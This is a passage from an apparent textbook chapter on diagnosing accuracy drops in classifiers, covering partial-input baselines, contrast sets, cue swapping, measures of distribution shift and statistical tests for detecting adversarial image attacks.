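Evaluators who suspect that a model relies on a particular cue can test for this without any target data. They keep the domain fixed, break the link between the cue and the label, and see whether accuracy falls. For the bear classifier, they would photograph polar bears on grass and brown bears on snow, at the old sites and with the old cameras. Because the domain stays the same, domain shift could not explain a fall in accuracy.

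Such photographs are hard to get, so evaluators usually use a substitute. They can give a second model only the part of the input that contains the suspected cue, edit examples so that the label changes but the cue stays, remove or swap the cue, or resample the data until the cue no longer predicts the label. Testing a second model on part of the input can only show that the data contain a cue. To find out whether the failing model uses it, evaluators have to change the cue and see whether that model's answers change.

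### Models that see only part of the input

In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence (the *hypothesis*) follows from another (the *premise*), which should be impossible without reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, where always giving the most common label would score 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9%, where the same baseline would score 35.4%.

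The cues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, and they took shortcuts. They could write a false sentence by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity, or turn a true sentence into one that might be true by adding a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". A sample answer in the SNLI instructions contained the words "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were later among the words that best predicted entailment.

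Language models that write such data leave cues too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on SNLI, so the models may leave similar cues.

The method takes little effort and works for any task whose input divides into parts that should all be necessary. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, applied it to tests in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. This should require comparing steps, but a classifier that scored the agent's written reasoning one step at a time picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found it in 58.8% of the 311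 runs.

Some cues come from the labelling. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) could verify a decisive wrong step, by replaying the run, in only 11.1% of failures on *τ*-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for agents. Where such steps are rare, the labelled step is nearly always the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is nearly always right. On the verified failures alone, rules based on position do little better than guessing.

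A high score from part of the input does not identify the cue, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out. It also does not show that a model given the full input relies on that cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested for this reliance in RoBERTa, a language model that scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% from the premise and hypothesis together. They took 300 examples that a simple model had solved, probably with the help of a cue, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that ignored the premise would have kept giving the old label.

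RoBERTa gave the new label 73% of the time on average. Its accuracy ranged from 42%, when the label changed from neutral to entailment, to 90%, when it changed from contradiction to entailment. A model that only counts words and short phrases scored 16%. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but the title's "they don't" is too strong. RoBERTa's accuracy was 18 points lower on the edited examples than on ordinary ones, and some reliance on the hypothesis or awkward edits could explain the drop. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and concluded that such reliance depends on the task and the data.

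A low score from a partial-input model doesn't show that a dataset is free of bias either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) hid the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. A with B meant entailment, A with D neutral and A with F contradiction, while C and E combined with the same three words in other ways. Since every code word occurs equally often with every label, a model that sees one sentence can only guess, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either. Something similar happens in SNLI itself, where adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised a classifier's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had failed before. One of these was "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera", apparently because children in photo captions who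 look at the camera are usually smiling.

Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to split the test set. DIIN, a strong model at the time, scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved and 72.7% on the others. They take this as a sign that the model relied heavily on the cues. However, the second group consists of one classifier's errors, and some of those examples may be harder for other reasons. Training on that group alone to remove the cues can also create new ones. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign that the label is *not* contradiction.

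### Edits that change the label and keep the cue

A *contrast set* is a test example together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts write them for ten datasets. The edits are small so that any cue in the original probably survives. The model's answer should change when the right answer does, whereas in an adversarial attack it should stay the same. The experts didn't consult a model while writing the edits, so the results don't reflect one model's particular weaknesses, unlike those on ImageNet-A. Most edits took one to three minutes.

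For four of the datasets, researchers who had not written the edits also took the test:

| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref: who or what does the text refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
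| ROPES: apply a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On IMDb, people did as well as before, so the edits probably did not make the reviews harder to judge. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points, nearly half the model's loss. With perhaps only 100 examples, this drop could be chance, but it could also mean that part of the model's loss is unrelated to a cue.

Recording what each edit changed helps identify the bias. In DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, questions about which of two events came first usually followed the order of the passage. The model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on the edited questions overall. It was 67.5 where the experts added a reasoning step, but only 47.3 where they changed the order of events. A careful reader should find reordering easier to handle than an extra step, so the model probably relied on the order of the text.

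Gardner and colleagues also report *consistency*, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. Suppose each set has two versions with opposite labels and the same cue. A model that uses only the cue gives both the same answer, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. In one test, a parser had to decide which word a phrase belongs to, usually with two plausible choices. Its consistency was 17.3%, so it seldom changed its answer when the phrase changed.

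Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested edits to both the premises and the hypotheses of SNLI pairs. A model trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4% on original test pairs, 74.3% when editors rewrote the hypothesis, and 54.3% when they rewrote the premise. Rewriting the premise changes the label but leaves the cues in the hypothesis in place, so we would expect a model that relied on those cues to lose the most there. The rewritten premises may also be less natural than the originals, which came from image captions.

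Retraining supports the first explanation. A model trained on 8,300 original pairs had 44.6% accuracy on rewritten premises. Training on the same number of pairs, including some rewritten ones, raised this to 64.6% and lowered accuracy on the original pairs only from 77.8% to 73.5%. But as with the retraining on HANS, the model also learned the editors' style from the rewritten pairs.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) warns that editors may change only a few of the features that properly determine the label. If every editor reverses a review by swapping "good" for "terrible", a model that relies only on those two words will pass the test. Gardner and colleagues accept more generally that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near a given example but cannot confirm that it is right.

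### Removing, swapping or moving the cue

A more direct test changes the cue and keeps the label the same. For images, evaluators can cut out the object and put it on a plain background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, did this with ImageNet pictures, and most models lost about 12 to 16 points. When the researchers instead removed the objects and filled in the gaps, six representative models still predicted the missing object's label in 13.3% of the pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes.

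But a dog on a black rectangle is unlike anything in the training data, so the 12 to 16 points include the effect of an unfamiliar picture. Swapping backgrounds allows a better comparison. *Noise or Signal* (2020) pastes each object onto a background from another picture of the same class (Mixed-Same) or of a random class (Mixed-Rand), and measures

$$\text{BG-gap}=\text{accuracy on Mixed-Same}-\text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

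Both sets contain cut edges and odd lighting, so the difference comes mostly from the background. The same control would work for a hospital's marker in an X-ray. A tester would paste a marker into every image and vary only which hospital it belongs to.

The 311 agent logs that Xu and Gao used show why controls matter. The researchers who created the runs had injected an error at one step of each, and the software then stopped recording the agent's reasoning. As a result, the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning in all but one run. Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, which moved this cue to the final step without moving the error.

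| Judge | Points lost when the cue moved |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the benchmark's labels | 98 to 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's labels | 31 to 36 |
| Qwen3-8B, before that training | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.0 |
| Classifier that reads one step at a time | 9.0 |

The classifier in the last row has no information about where the reasoning stops, so its drop in score estimates the harm done by the added text itself. The scores of judges trained on the labels dropped far more, which is strong evidence that these judges relied on the cue. Before the change, they scored 99.7% to 100%, and no leaderboard could have distinguished them from judges that compared the steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had equal access to the cue but hardly used it.

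When the cue moved to the final step, the trained judges mostly didn't follow it, although a judge that relies on the cue might be expected to. At most 8.4% of the answers that had matched the cue moved to the final step, and the other wrong answers were at other steps after the error. An evaluator who counted only the answers that followed the cue would have missed the problem.

### How much of a drop a cue explains

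If the source data record the cue, evaluators can divide the examples into those where it agrees with the label and those where it conflicts. Let $k$ be the share of conflicts, and $A_{\text{agree}}$ and $A_{\text{conf}}$ the model's accuracy in the two groups. Then

$$A(k)=(1-k)\,A_{\text{agree}}+k\,A_{\text{conf}}.$$

Suppose a classifier gets 92% right where cue and label agree and 61% where they conflict, and that conflicts make up 3% of the source data and 40% of the target data. The formula gives

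$$A(0.03)=0.97\times92\%+0.03\times61\%=91.1\%,$$
$$A(0.40)=0.60\times92\%+0.40\times61\%=79.6\%.$$

If the actual target score is 72%, the total drop is 19.1 points. The weaker link between cue and label explains about 11.5 of them, or 60%, and the other 7.6 need another explanation.

This calculation assumes that accuracy within each group is the same in the target data as in the source data, so that only the mix has changed. Evaluators can check the assumption if they have labels for the target data and know where the cue occurs. They might find 86% and 51%, which also gives 72% overall. Both groups would then have got worse, as one would expect if a new domain had made everything harder. The split would also depend somewhat on the order of calculation, because with the target accuracies the change of mix costs 13 points instead of 11.5. (Shapley attribution would average the two.)

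Conflicts are rare in the source data, which makes these estimates less precise. Only 300 of the 10,000 held-out examples are conflicts, so the 61% has a margin of error of 5.5 points and the explained part has a margin of about 2 points. With 1,000 held-out examples, only 30 would be conflicts, and the explained part could be anywhere from 5 to 18 points.

Wrong labels are the more serious problem. In a task with two classes, a wrong label turns an ordinary example into an apparent conflict. If 1% of the source labels are wrong, such examples make up about a third of the conflict group, and the model is usually marked wrong on them for giving the right answer. Its accuracy on genuine conflicts would then be about 87%, the predicted target score about 90%, and the cue would explain roughly one point of the drop. Because there are so few conflicts, checking all their labels by hand is worthwhile.

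Even with perfect labels, the comparison is between different examples, which may differ in more than their backgrounds. Polar bears photographed on grass may also be further from the camera, or behind glass in zoos. If accuracy falls by a similar amount when evaluators swap the background in the same photographs, there is much stronger evidence that the background explains the drop.

### Varying the strength of the cue

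Recent tests change the cue in steps and plot the model's score against its strength. Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, did this by resampling five text datasets, each with a yes-or-no label $Y$ and a yes-or-no attribute $Z$ that should not matter. They define

$$\alpha=\frac{P(Y=1\mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1\mid Z=0)}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the attribute does not predict the label. They kept both labels and both values of the attribute equally common, so the attribute agrees with the label in five examples out of six at $\alpha=5$, and in one out of six at $\alpha=0.2$. They trained models at one of these extremes, tested them over a range of $\alpha$, and fitted a straight line to the score against $\log\alpha$. A steep line means that the model depends on the attribute.

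Cues of the same strength did very different amounts of harm on different datasets. For one method trained at $\alpha=0.2$, the slope was 0.289 on hate speech and 0.020 on Amazon reviews. If the logarithm is to base ten, the score, which runs from 0 to 1, changes by about 0.40 on hate speech and 0.03 on Amazon reviews between $\alpha=0.2$ and $\alpha=5$. How often a cue agrees with the label is evidently a poor guide to how much a model relies on it.

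A flat line can also mislead. Sheng and colleagues compared three ways of subtracting an attribute's influence from the language model GPT-2. On comments from the Civil Comments dataset, with training at $\alpha=0.2$, they got these results:

| Method | Slope | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subtraction | 0.271 | 0.748 |
| Subtraction with a simplified, linear model | 0.029 | 0.552 |
| Combination of the two | 0.073 | 0.847 |

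The linear version has the flattest line, but guessing would score about 0.5 on this measure. The model ignores the attribute because it has learned little overall. Reports should therefore always give the score alongside the slope.

When the score is accuracy, resampling at many strengths adds nothing to the two group scores, since $A(k)$ is a straight line in $k$. It is more informative to change the cue within each example, as Bersch and colleagues did with backgrounds. They began with ten image classifiers, each of which stores a list of numbers $u_i$ for every class $i$. The distance between two classes is

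$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

rescaled and averaged over the ten classifiers, so classes that look alike are close together. They then pasted objects onto 1,137 emptied backgrounds, choosing classes at every distance from the one that the background came from.

All 35 models tested did worse as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs. Every picture in the comparison was a composite, so clumsy editing cannot easily explain the trend. The trend also persisted after controlling for the object's size, its position and the particular pictures. CLIP showed the same decline. This decline is an average, and accuracy rose with distance for a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones.

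The result also depends on how distance is measured. Taking distances from the classifiers themselves might make the test circular, so Bersch and colleagues repeated it with distances from independently trained image models, and the decline remained. The curves looked different with distances from a dictionary of word meanings or from CLIP's text encoder. "Strength" here means visual similarity as image models represent it, and a person might rank the backgrounds differently.

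### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Evaluators can also measure how much the link between features and labels has changed between two datasets, without testing the model that failed. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench* (2021), consider features $z$ that do not determine the label, such as the background. Let $p$ and $q$ be their distributions in the source and target data. Some of these features occur in only one of the datasets (the set $\mathcal S$) and others occur in both (the set $\mathcal T$). *Diversity shift* measures new kinds of input:

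$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz.$$

*Correlation shift* measures a changed link between feature and label:

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. For the bears, snow and grass each appear in half of the photographs, and the share of snow pictures that show polar bears falls from 0.9 in the source data to 0.7 in the target data. The class shares in grass pictures change by the same amount. Diversity shift is 0, and correlation shift is $\frac12\times(0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.4)=0.2$. If instead half of the target photographs were taken at night and none of the source photographs were, diversity shift is $\frac12\times0.5=0.25$ and correlation shift is 0.

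Real features are not so easy to list. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell source from target examples when it sees both the input and the label, then apply the formulas to the features it has learned. Their estimates for some well-known benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | What differs between source and target | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap location | 0.92 | 0.00 |
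| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons and sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that made the tissue slide | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between a digit and its colour | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between hair colour and gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between animal or vehicle and setting | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-v2 | Re-collected test set | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a classifier got wrong | 0.02 | 0.06 |

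The CelebA version was made by resampling. Women make up 96% of the blond people in the first training set and half of those in the test set.

The measures work well in simple cases. When Ye and colleagues kept the link between digit and colour the same in both datasets, the estimated correlation shift was zero. When they tinted only the target digits blue, diversity shift rose to 0.93. The estimates are rougher for photographs. The value for Camelyon17 has a standard error of 0.80 and exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1.

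The estimates are also easy to over-interpret. ImageNet-v2 gets estimates close to those for Colored MNIST, although classifiers lose far less accuracy on it. ImageNet-A scores near zero on both measures, although ordinary classifiers did very badly on it when it was released. Ye and colleagues say that the size of a shift does not indicate how difficult a dataset is. The network that produces the estimates is trained to find any feature that distinguishes the datasets, and the model under investigation may never have used that feature.

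A correlation shift of zero also doesn't rule out dataset bias. Suppose a classifier relies on grass, and the new site has only bare rock. Grass then occurs in only one of the datasets, so under the formulas, this is diversity shift. The same may happen with camera traps, where cropping out the background halved the gap between old and new locations.

The distinction helps in choosing a repair. Ye and colleagues tried 15 special training methods, and none consistently beat ordinary training on both kinds of benchmark. VREx, which tries to equalise the error across several training sets, scored 56.3% on Colored MNIST against 29.9% for ordinary training, but it made no clear difference on CelebA and NICO.

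### When nobody knows the cue

All of these tests of a model need a suspect. In text, Gururangan and colleagues looked for candidates by computing, for every word $w$ and label $c$,

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

This is zero if the word is equally common with every label and positive if it is more common with label $c$ than overall. They added 100 to every count so that rare words would not top the list by chance. Even the words most strongly associated with a label were not very frequent, so SNLI has many cues that each appear in few examples. Length was also a cue, as half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

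For familiar tasks, testers can start from lists of known cues. Li and colleagues mention fact-checking models that do well without using the evidence, and news summaries that draw mostly on the first half of the article.

Tables of numbers are harder to inspect by eye. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the answer is the cosine of one column, but a second column happens to equal the answer in every training row. A model will learn to copy the second column, and nothing about that column looks odd until it stops matching the answer.

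For images, people can describe how each picture differs from a typical one. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, had annotators compare 50,000 ImageNet pictures with three typical pictures of the same class and tick any of 16 differences, such as pose, lighting or background. For each difference they computed

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on pictures with that difference}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}.$$

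A ratio of 2 means twice the usual error rate. Across 2,200 models, the ratios were highest for pictures with unusual textures, unusual subtypes (such as rare breeds) or partly hidden objects. But a high ratio only suggests a possible cause. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's labels were least accurate for the same kinds of picture, so some of the models' errors may be mistakes in the labels. To test whether texture causes errors, evaluators would still have to change the texture alone.

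There may still be a cue even if the search finds nothing. Annotators can only tick differences listed on the form, and word counts miss cues made of a combination of words, like Feng's code words. Feng and colleagues observe that nobody can list every shortcut a model might use, because a complete list of tests would amount to a program that solves the task. In the worked example, the 7.6 points that the known cue doesn't explain could therefore come from a new domain, an attacker, or a second cue that nobody has thought of.

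## Testing for an attack

When a known cue explains only part of a drop in performance, an attacker may have caused some of the rest. An attack requires someone to choose or alter the inputs, so the most direct evidence is about the files and the people who handled them. Evaluators can often gather this evidence before they examine the model.

### Where the inputs came from

A good first step is to sort the errors by who supplied the input. Suppose, as before, that someone altered 200 of the 900 new photographs, and that the classifier gets all of those wrong and a tenth of the others. If the 200 came from three accounts that opened in the same week, the error rate is 100% for those accounts and 10% for everyone else. A change of region or camera would rarely produce such a sharp difference between accounts, but it could produce a smaller one, because photographs from a new site also tend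 to arrive through a new account.

It therefore helps to know who gains from the errors. Suppose customs officers use the classifier to find protected tortoises in sellers' photographs. A smuggler gains if the classifier takes a tortoise for a legal animal, but hardly anyone gains if it takes a legal animal for a tortoise. If it now misses 60% of tortoises instead of 10%, but raises no more false alarms, an attack is plausible. If both kinds of error have increased, poor light is a better guess. An increase in missed tortoises alone doesn't prove an attack, since tortoises may be hard to see in the dark. Some attackers, such as vandals, also have no obvious stake in the outcome.

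Server logs can also help. An attacker who cannot see inside the model may have to try many versions of an input, which leaves many near-identical queries in the logs. In *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), SimBA, an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs, cut an image classifier's accuracy to 5.5% with a budget of 1,000 queries. But an attacker can also prepare the inputs on a similar model of their own, and then the logs may contain nothing unusual.

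Finally, evaluators can look for the original picture, such as the raw camera file or an earlier upload. If the model gets the original right and the new version wrong, the alteration caused the error. The alteration may still be innocent, because websites routinely compress and resize pictures. An attack may also have no original. The smuggler could photograph a real tortoise from an odd angle, or pick out pictures that the classifier happens to get wrong, which is how researchers assembled ImageNet-A.

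### Comparing the alteration with random noise

If evaluators have the original images, they can check whether the alteration hurts the model's performance more than a random change of the same size. Let $x$ be an original image and $x+\delta$ the suspect version.

1. For every pixel value, keep the size of the change $\delta_i$ but choose its sign at random.
2. Add this scrambled change to the original.
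3. Compare the model's accuracy on the originals, the suspect versions and the scrambled versions.

A simple model shows why an attack should stand out. Suppose a classifier computes a score $\sum_i w_i x_i$ from $d$ pixel values, and each value may change by at most $\epsilon$. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the score the same way, while random changes mostly cancel out:

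$$\text{attack: } \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|,\qquad \text{typical random change: } \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all the weights have the same magnitude, the attack moves the score $\sqrt{d}$ times as far. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values, so the ratio is about 55. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in much this way.

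The results of Yun and colleagues fit this picture. Their classifier got 92.5% of CIFAR-10's test images right. They then attacked it with PGD, a method that follows the model's gradients in many small steps, and let it change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. The classifier got none of the attacked images right. They had also built a detector and set it to flag 5% of ordinary images. It flagged 99% of the attacked images, but only 4.5% of images with random noise of up to the same size. (They had left out images on which the noise changed the classifier's answer.)

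They also measured how a change grows inside the network. Let $d_k$ be the squared difference between the original and the altered image at layer $k$, divided by the number of values in that layer. The growth from one layer to the next is roughly

$$A_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}.$$

Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, attacks pushed $A_k$ above its normal limit in at least one layer in 87.5% of cases, compared with 3.6% for cropping, flipping and random noise. This comparison does not control for the size of the change, because cropping and flipping alter far more of the picture than an attack does. Dividing by the change at the previous layer removes some of the effect of size.

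The table gives three invented results for the animal classifier.

| Accuracy on originals | With scrambled changes | With the suspect changes | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 20% | The direction of the changes matters, as in an attack |
| 90% | 42% | 40% | Any change of this size harms the model |
| 70% | 70% | 69% | The alteration did not cause the errors |

An alteration that does more harm than scrambled changes is not conclusive evidence of an attack. Darkening a photograph can do so without anyone aiming at the model, because it moves every pixel value in the same direction. Another check is to add each image's alteration to a different image. Most attacks compute the alteration for one image, so it should do less harm on others, whereas the same darkening would harm many photographs. This check fails if the attacker computed a single alteration that works on most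 images. For text, a rough equivalent of adding random noise is to replace letters or words at random, as many as the suspect edit replaced.

### Testing a batch of inputs

Often no originals exist, and evaluators have only a pile of recent inputs. They can still test whether the pile as a whole looks like ordinary data. A recent method comes from Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD* (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection). It is a *two-sample test*, which means that it compares two sets of examples and asks whether they could have come from the same distribution:

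1. Take a reference set of inputs known to be clean and a batch of new ones.
2. Compute the learned representation $\varphi(x)$ of each input, then a number $T$ that measures how much the two sets differ.
3. Pool the inputs, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the number again. Do this $R$ times to get $T_1,\dots,T_R$.
4. Flag the batch if few of the random splits differ as much as the real one did, that is, if

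$$\frac{1+\#\{r: T_r\ge T\}}{R+1}\le 0.05.$$

With 100 random splits, the test flags a batch only if at most four of them match or exceed $T$. In a clean batch, the real split is no different from a random one, so the test flags at most 5% of clean batches.

USAD combines two measures of difference. *Variance discrepancy* compares how spread out the two sets are. It uses a similarity $\ell$ that is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The spread of a set $Z$ is 1 minus the average similarity between its members:

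$$V(Z)=1-\frac{1}{|Z|(|Z|-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\ell\bigl(\varphi(z_i),\varphi(z_j)\bigr),\qquad \text{VD}=\bigl(V(X)-V(Y)\bigr)^2.$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.4 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6, and VD is 0.04. The idea is that attacks push inputs away from where ordinary inputs lie, which makes the batch more scattered or more tightly bunched than usual.

*Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy* (PCD) compares how stable the individual inputs are. USAD adds random noise to each input 200 times and records how the representation varies:

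$$\Sigma_x=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\varphi(x+\eta_k)-\bar\varphi_x\bigr)\bigl(\varphi(x+\eta_k)-\bar\varphi_x\bigr)^{\top}.$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th noise term, $K$ is 200 and $\bar\varphi_x$ is the average representation. PCD measures how much these matrices differ between the two sets. An attack often stops soon after the input crosses the boundary between two classes, so noise should disturb attacked inputs more than clean ones.

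Zhou and colleagues used artificial data to check that the two measures respond to different things. As they spread the new points out, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the points towards the boundary instead, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD hardly changed.

USAD flagged every batch of CIFAR-10 images that PGD had changed by at most 4/255, even with ten images per batch. SAMMD, an earlier test that compares average representations, flagged 29% of them. Weaker attacks are harder to detect. With changes of at most 1/255 and batches of 50, VD alone flagged 26% to 79% of batches, depending on the attack.

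However, the test's null hypothesis is that the inputs come from the same distribution as the reference set, so rejecting it shows only that the batch is different. Night photographs may also scatter more widely or lie closer to a boundary. Zhou and colleagues say that harmless shifts may set off the test. The test can also miss an attack that shifts all the representations together without changing their spread or stability.

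### Harmless changes that set off the alarm

Zhou and colleagues ran PCD and VD separately on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs collected later in much the same way as CIFAR-10's test images. PCD flagged 7.8% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.8%, against a nominal rate of 5%. Both flagged every batch of PGD-attacked images. When the researchers raised the thresholds until each measure flagged only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, PCD still flagged 99.6% of the attacked batches and VD flagged 99.9%.

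That is encouraging, but one mild shift is weak evidence. CIFAR-10.1 was designed to imitate CIFAR-10, so we would expect few of its batches to look unusual. The researchers also set the 1% threshold using CIFAR-10.1, whereas an evaluator with an unexplained drop doesn't know in advance what a harmless batch from the new source looks like. In addition, every image in the attacked batches had been attacked. A severe harmless shift could easily look more unusual than a weak or partial attack.

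Yun and colleagues tested more kinds of harmless change, but with a different detector, which examines one image at a time and combines two scores. The first score measures how badly small auxiliary networks, trained on ordinary images, reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from that of the last layer. The second measures how much the classifier's answer changes when the image changes slightly. Yun and colleagues set the detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary images, then altered the images without attacking them.

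| Harmless change | False alarms, original threshold | False alarms, recalibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

An evaluator who had tested the detector only on changes in brightness and contrast would have thought it safe to use at a new site. If that site's cameras produced coarse, pixelated images, the detector would have reported an attack on nearly four in five of them.

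The last column shows the effect of *recalibration*, which means setting the threshold again with harmless images from the new source. To allow a share $a$ of false alarms, one sorts the scores of $n$ such images from lowest to highest and uses the score in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-a)\rceil$$

as the new threshold. With 5,000 images and $a=0.05$, this is the 4,751st score. The detector then flags about 5% of harmless images, provided that future ones resemble those used to set the threshold. A threshold high enough to let pixelated images through may also let more attacks through, so evaluators have to measure the detection rate again.

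Recalibration also requires images from the new source that nobody has attacked. If evaluators use the suspect images, the threshold may rise until the attacked ones pass. If staff at the new site took some of the photographs themselves, those could serve as the reference set for USAD or as calibration images for a detector like Yun's. A flag would then mean that the suspect photographs differ from trusted ones taken at the same place with the same cameras, which makes domain shift a much less likely explanation.

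### When few inputs are attacked

All these tests get weaker as the share of attacked inputs falls. Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images with images that PGD had changed by up to 8/255, and compared each batch with 100 clean reference images. The table shows how often USAD flagged the batch.

| Share attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
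| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | 4% (no attacked images) | 6% | 7% |

At 1% or 2%, the results are hardly distinguishable from the 5% of false alarms expected in clean batches. The measured difference shrinks in proportion to the attacked share, so halving the share requires about four times as much data for the same chance of detection. And the relevant amount of data is not just the size of the batch. With $n$ reference inputs and $m$ new ones, the effective sample size is

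$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{n+m}.$$

With 100 reference images, the test's effective sample size is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000. It cannot exceed 100, however large the batch. To find rare attacks, evaluators therefore need a larger reference set as well as a larger batch.

This weakness matters less for explaining a large drop in accuracy than it does for security. An attacker who alters 1% of the inputs can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. To bring the animal classifier from 90% down to 70%, the attacker has to alter at least a fifth of the photographs. In another experiment, with changes of up to 4/255, USAD flagged 35% of batches of 50 images when a fifth of the images were attacked. If the 900 new photographs were split into 18 batches with that share of attacked images, USAD would flag about six batches, compared with about one if all the photographs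 were clean.

Detectors that judge inputs one at a time have a further problem. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 1,000 inputs, of which 10 are attacked. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% raises about 50 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten attacked inputs, only about one flagged input in six is an attack. More generally, if a share $\eta$ of inputs are attacked, the detector catches a share $t$ of those, and it flags a share $a$ of clean inputs, then

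$$P(\text{attacked}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\eta t}{\eta t+(1-\eta)a}.$$

If two ninths of the photographs are attacked and the detector catches 90% of the attacked ones, with the same false-alarm rate, then 84% of the photographs it flags were attacked. So a flag from the same detector can be nearly worthless or quite informative, depending on how common attacks are.

An attacker who knows which detector is in use can usually weaken it by designing inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector.

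### Why attacks and dataset bias overlap

Suppose the evidence does point to an attack. The model may still have a dataset bias that made the attack possible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for such a connection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, with an experiment that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated on CIFAR-10:

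1. Take a training image, for example of a cat, and pick another class at random, for example "ship".
2. Alter the image slightly until a trained network classifies it as a ship. People still see a cat.
3. Label the altered image "ship".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, most of the labels in this training set look wrong. Yet the new network got 62.0% of ordinary test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the attack always targeted the next class in the list, so every cat had the label "deer". The network trained on that version got 33.4% of test images right, whereas a network that relied on the visible animal would have got all of them wrong.

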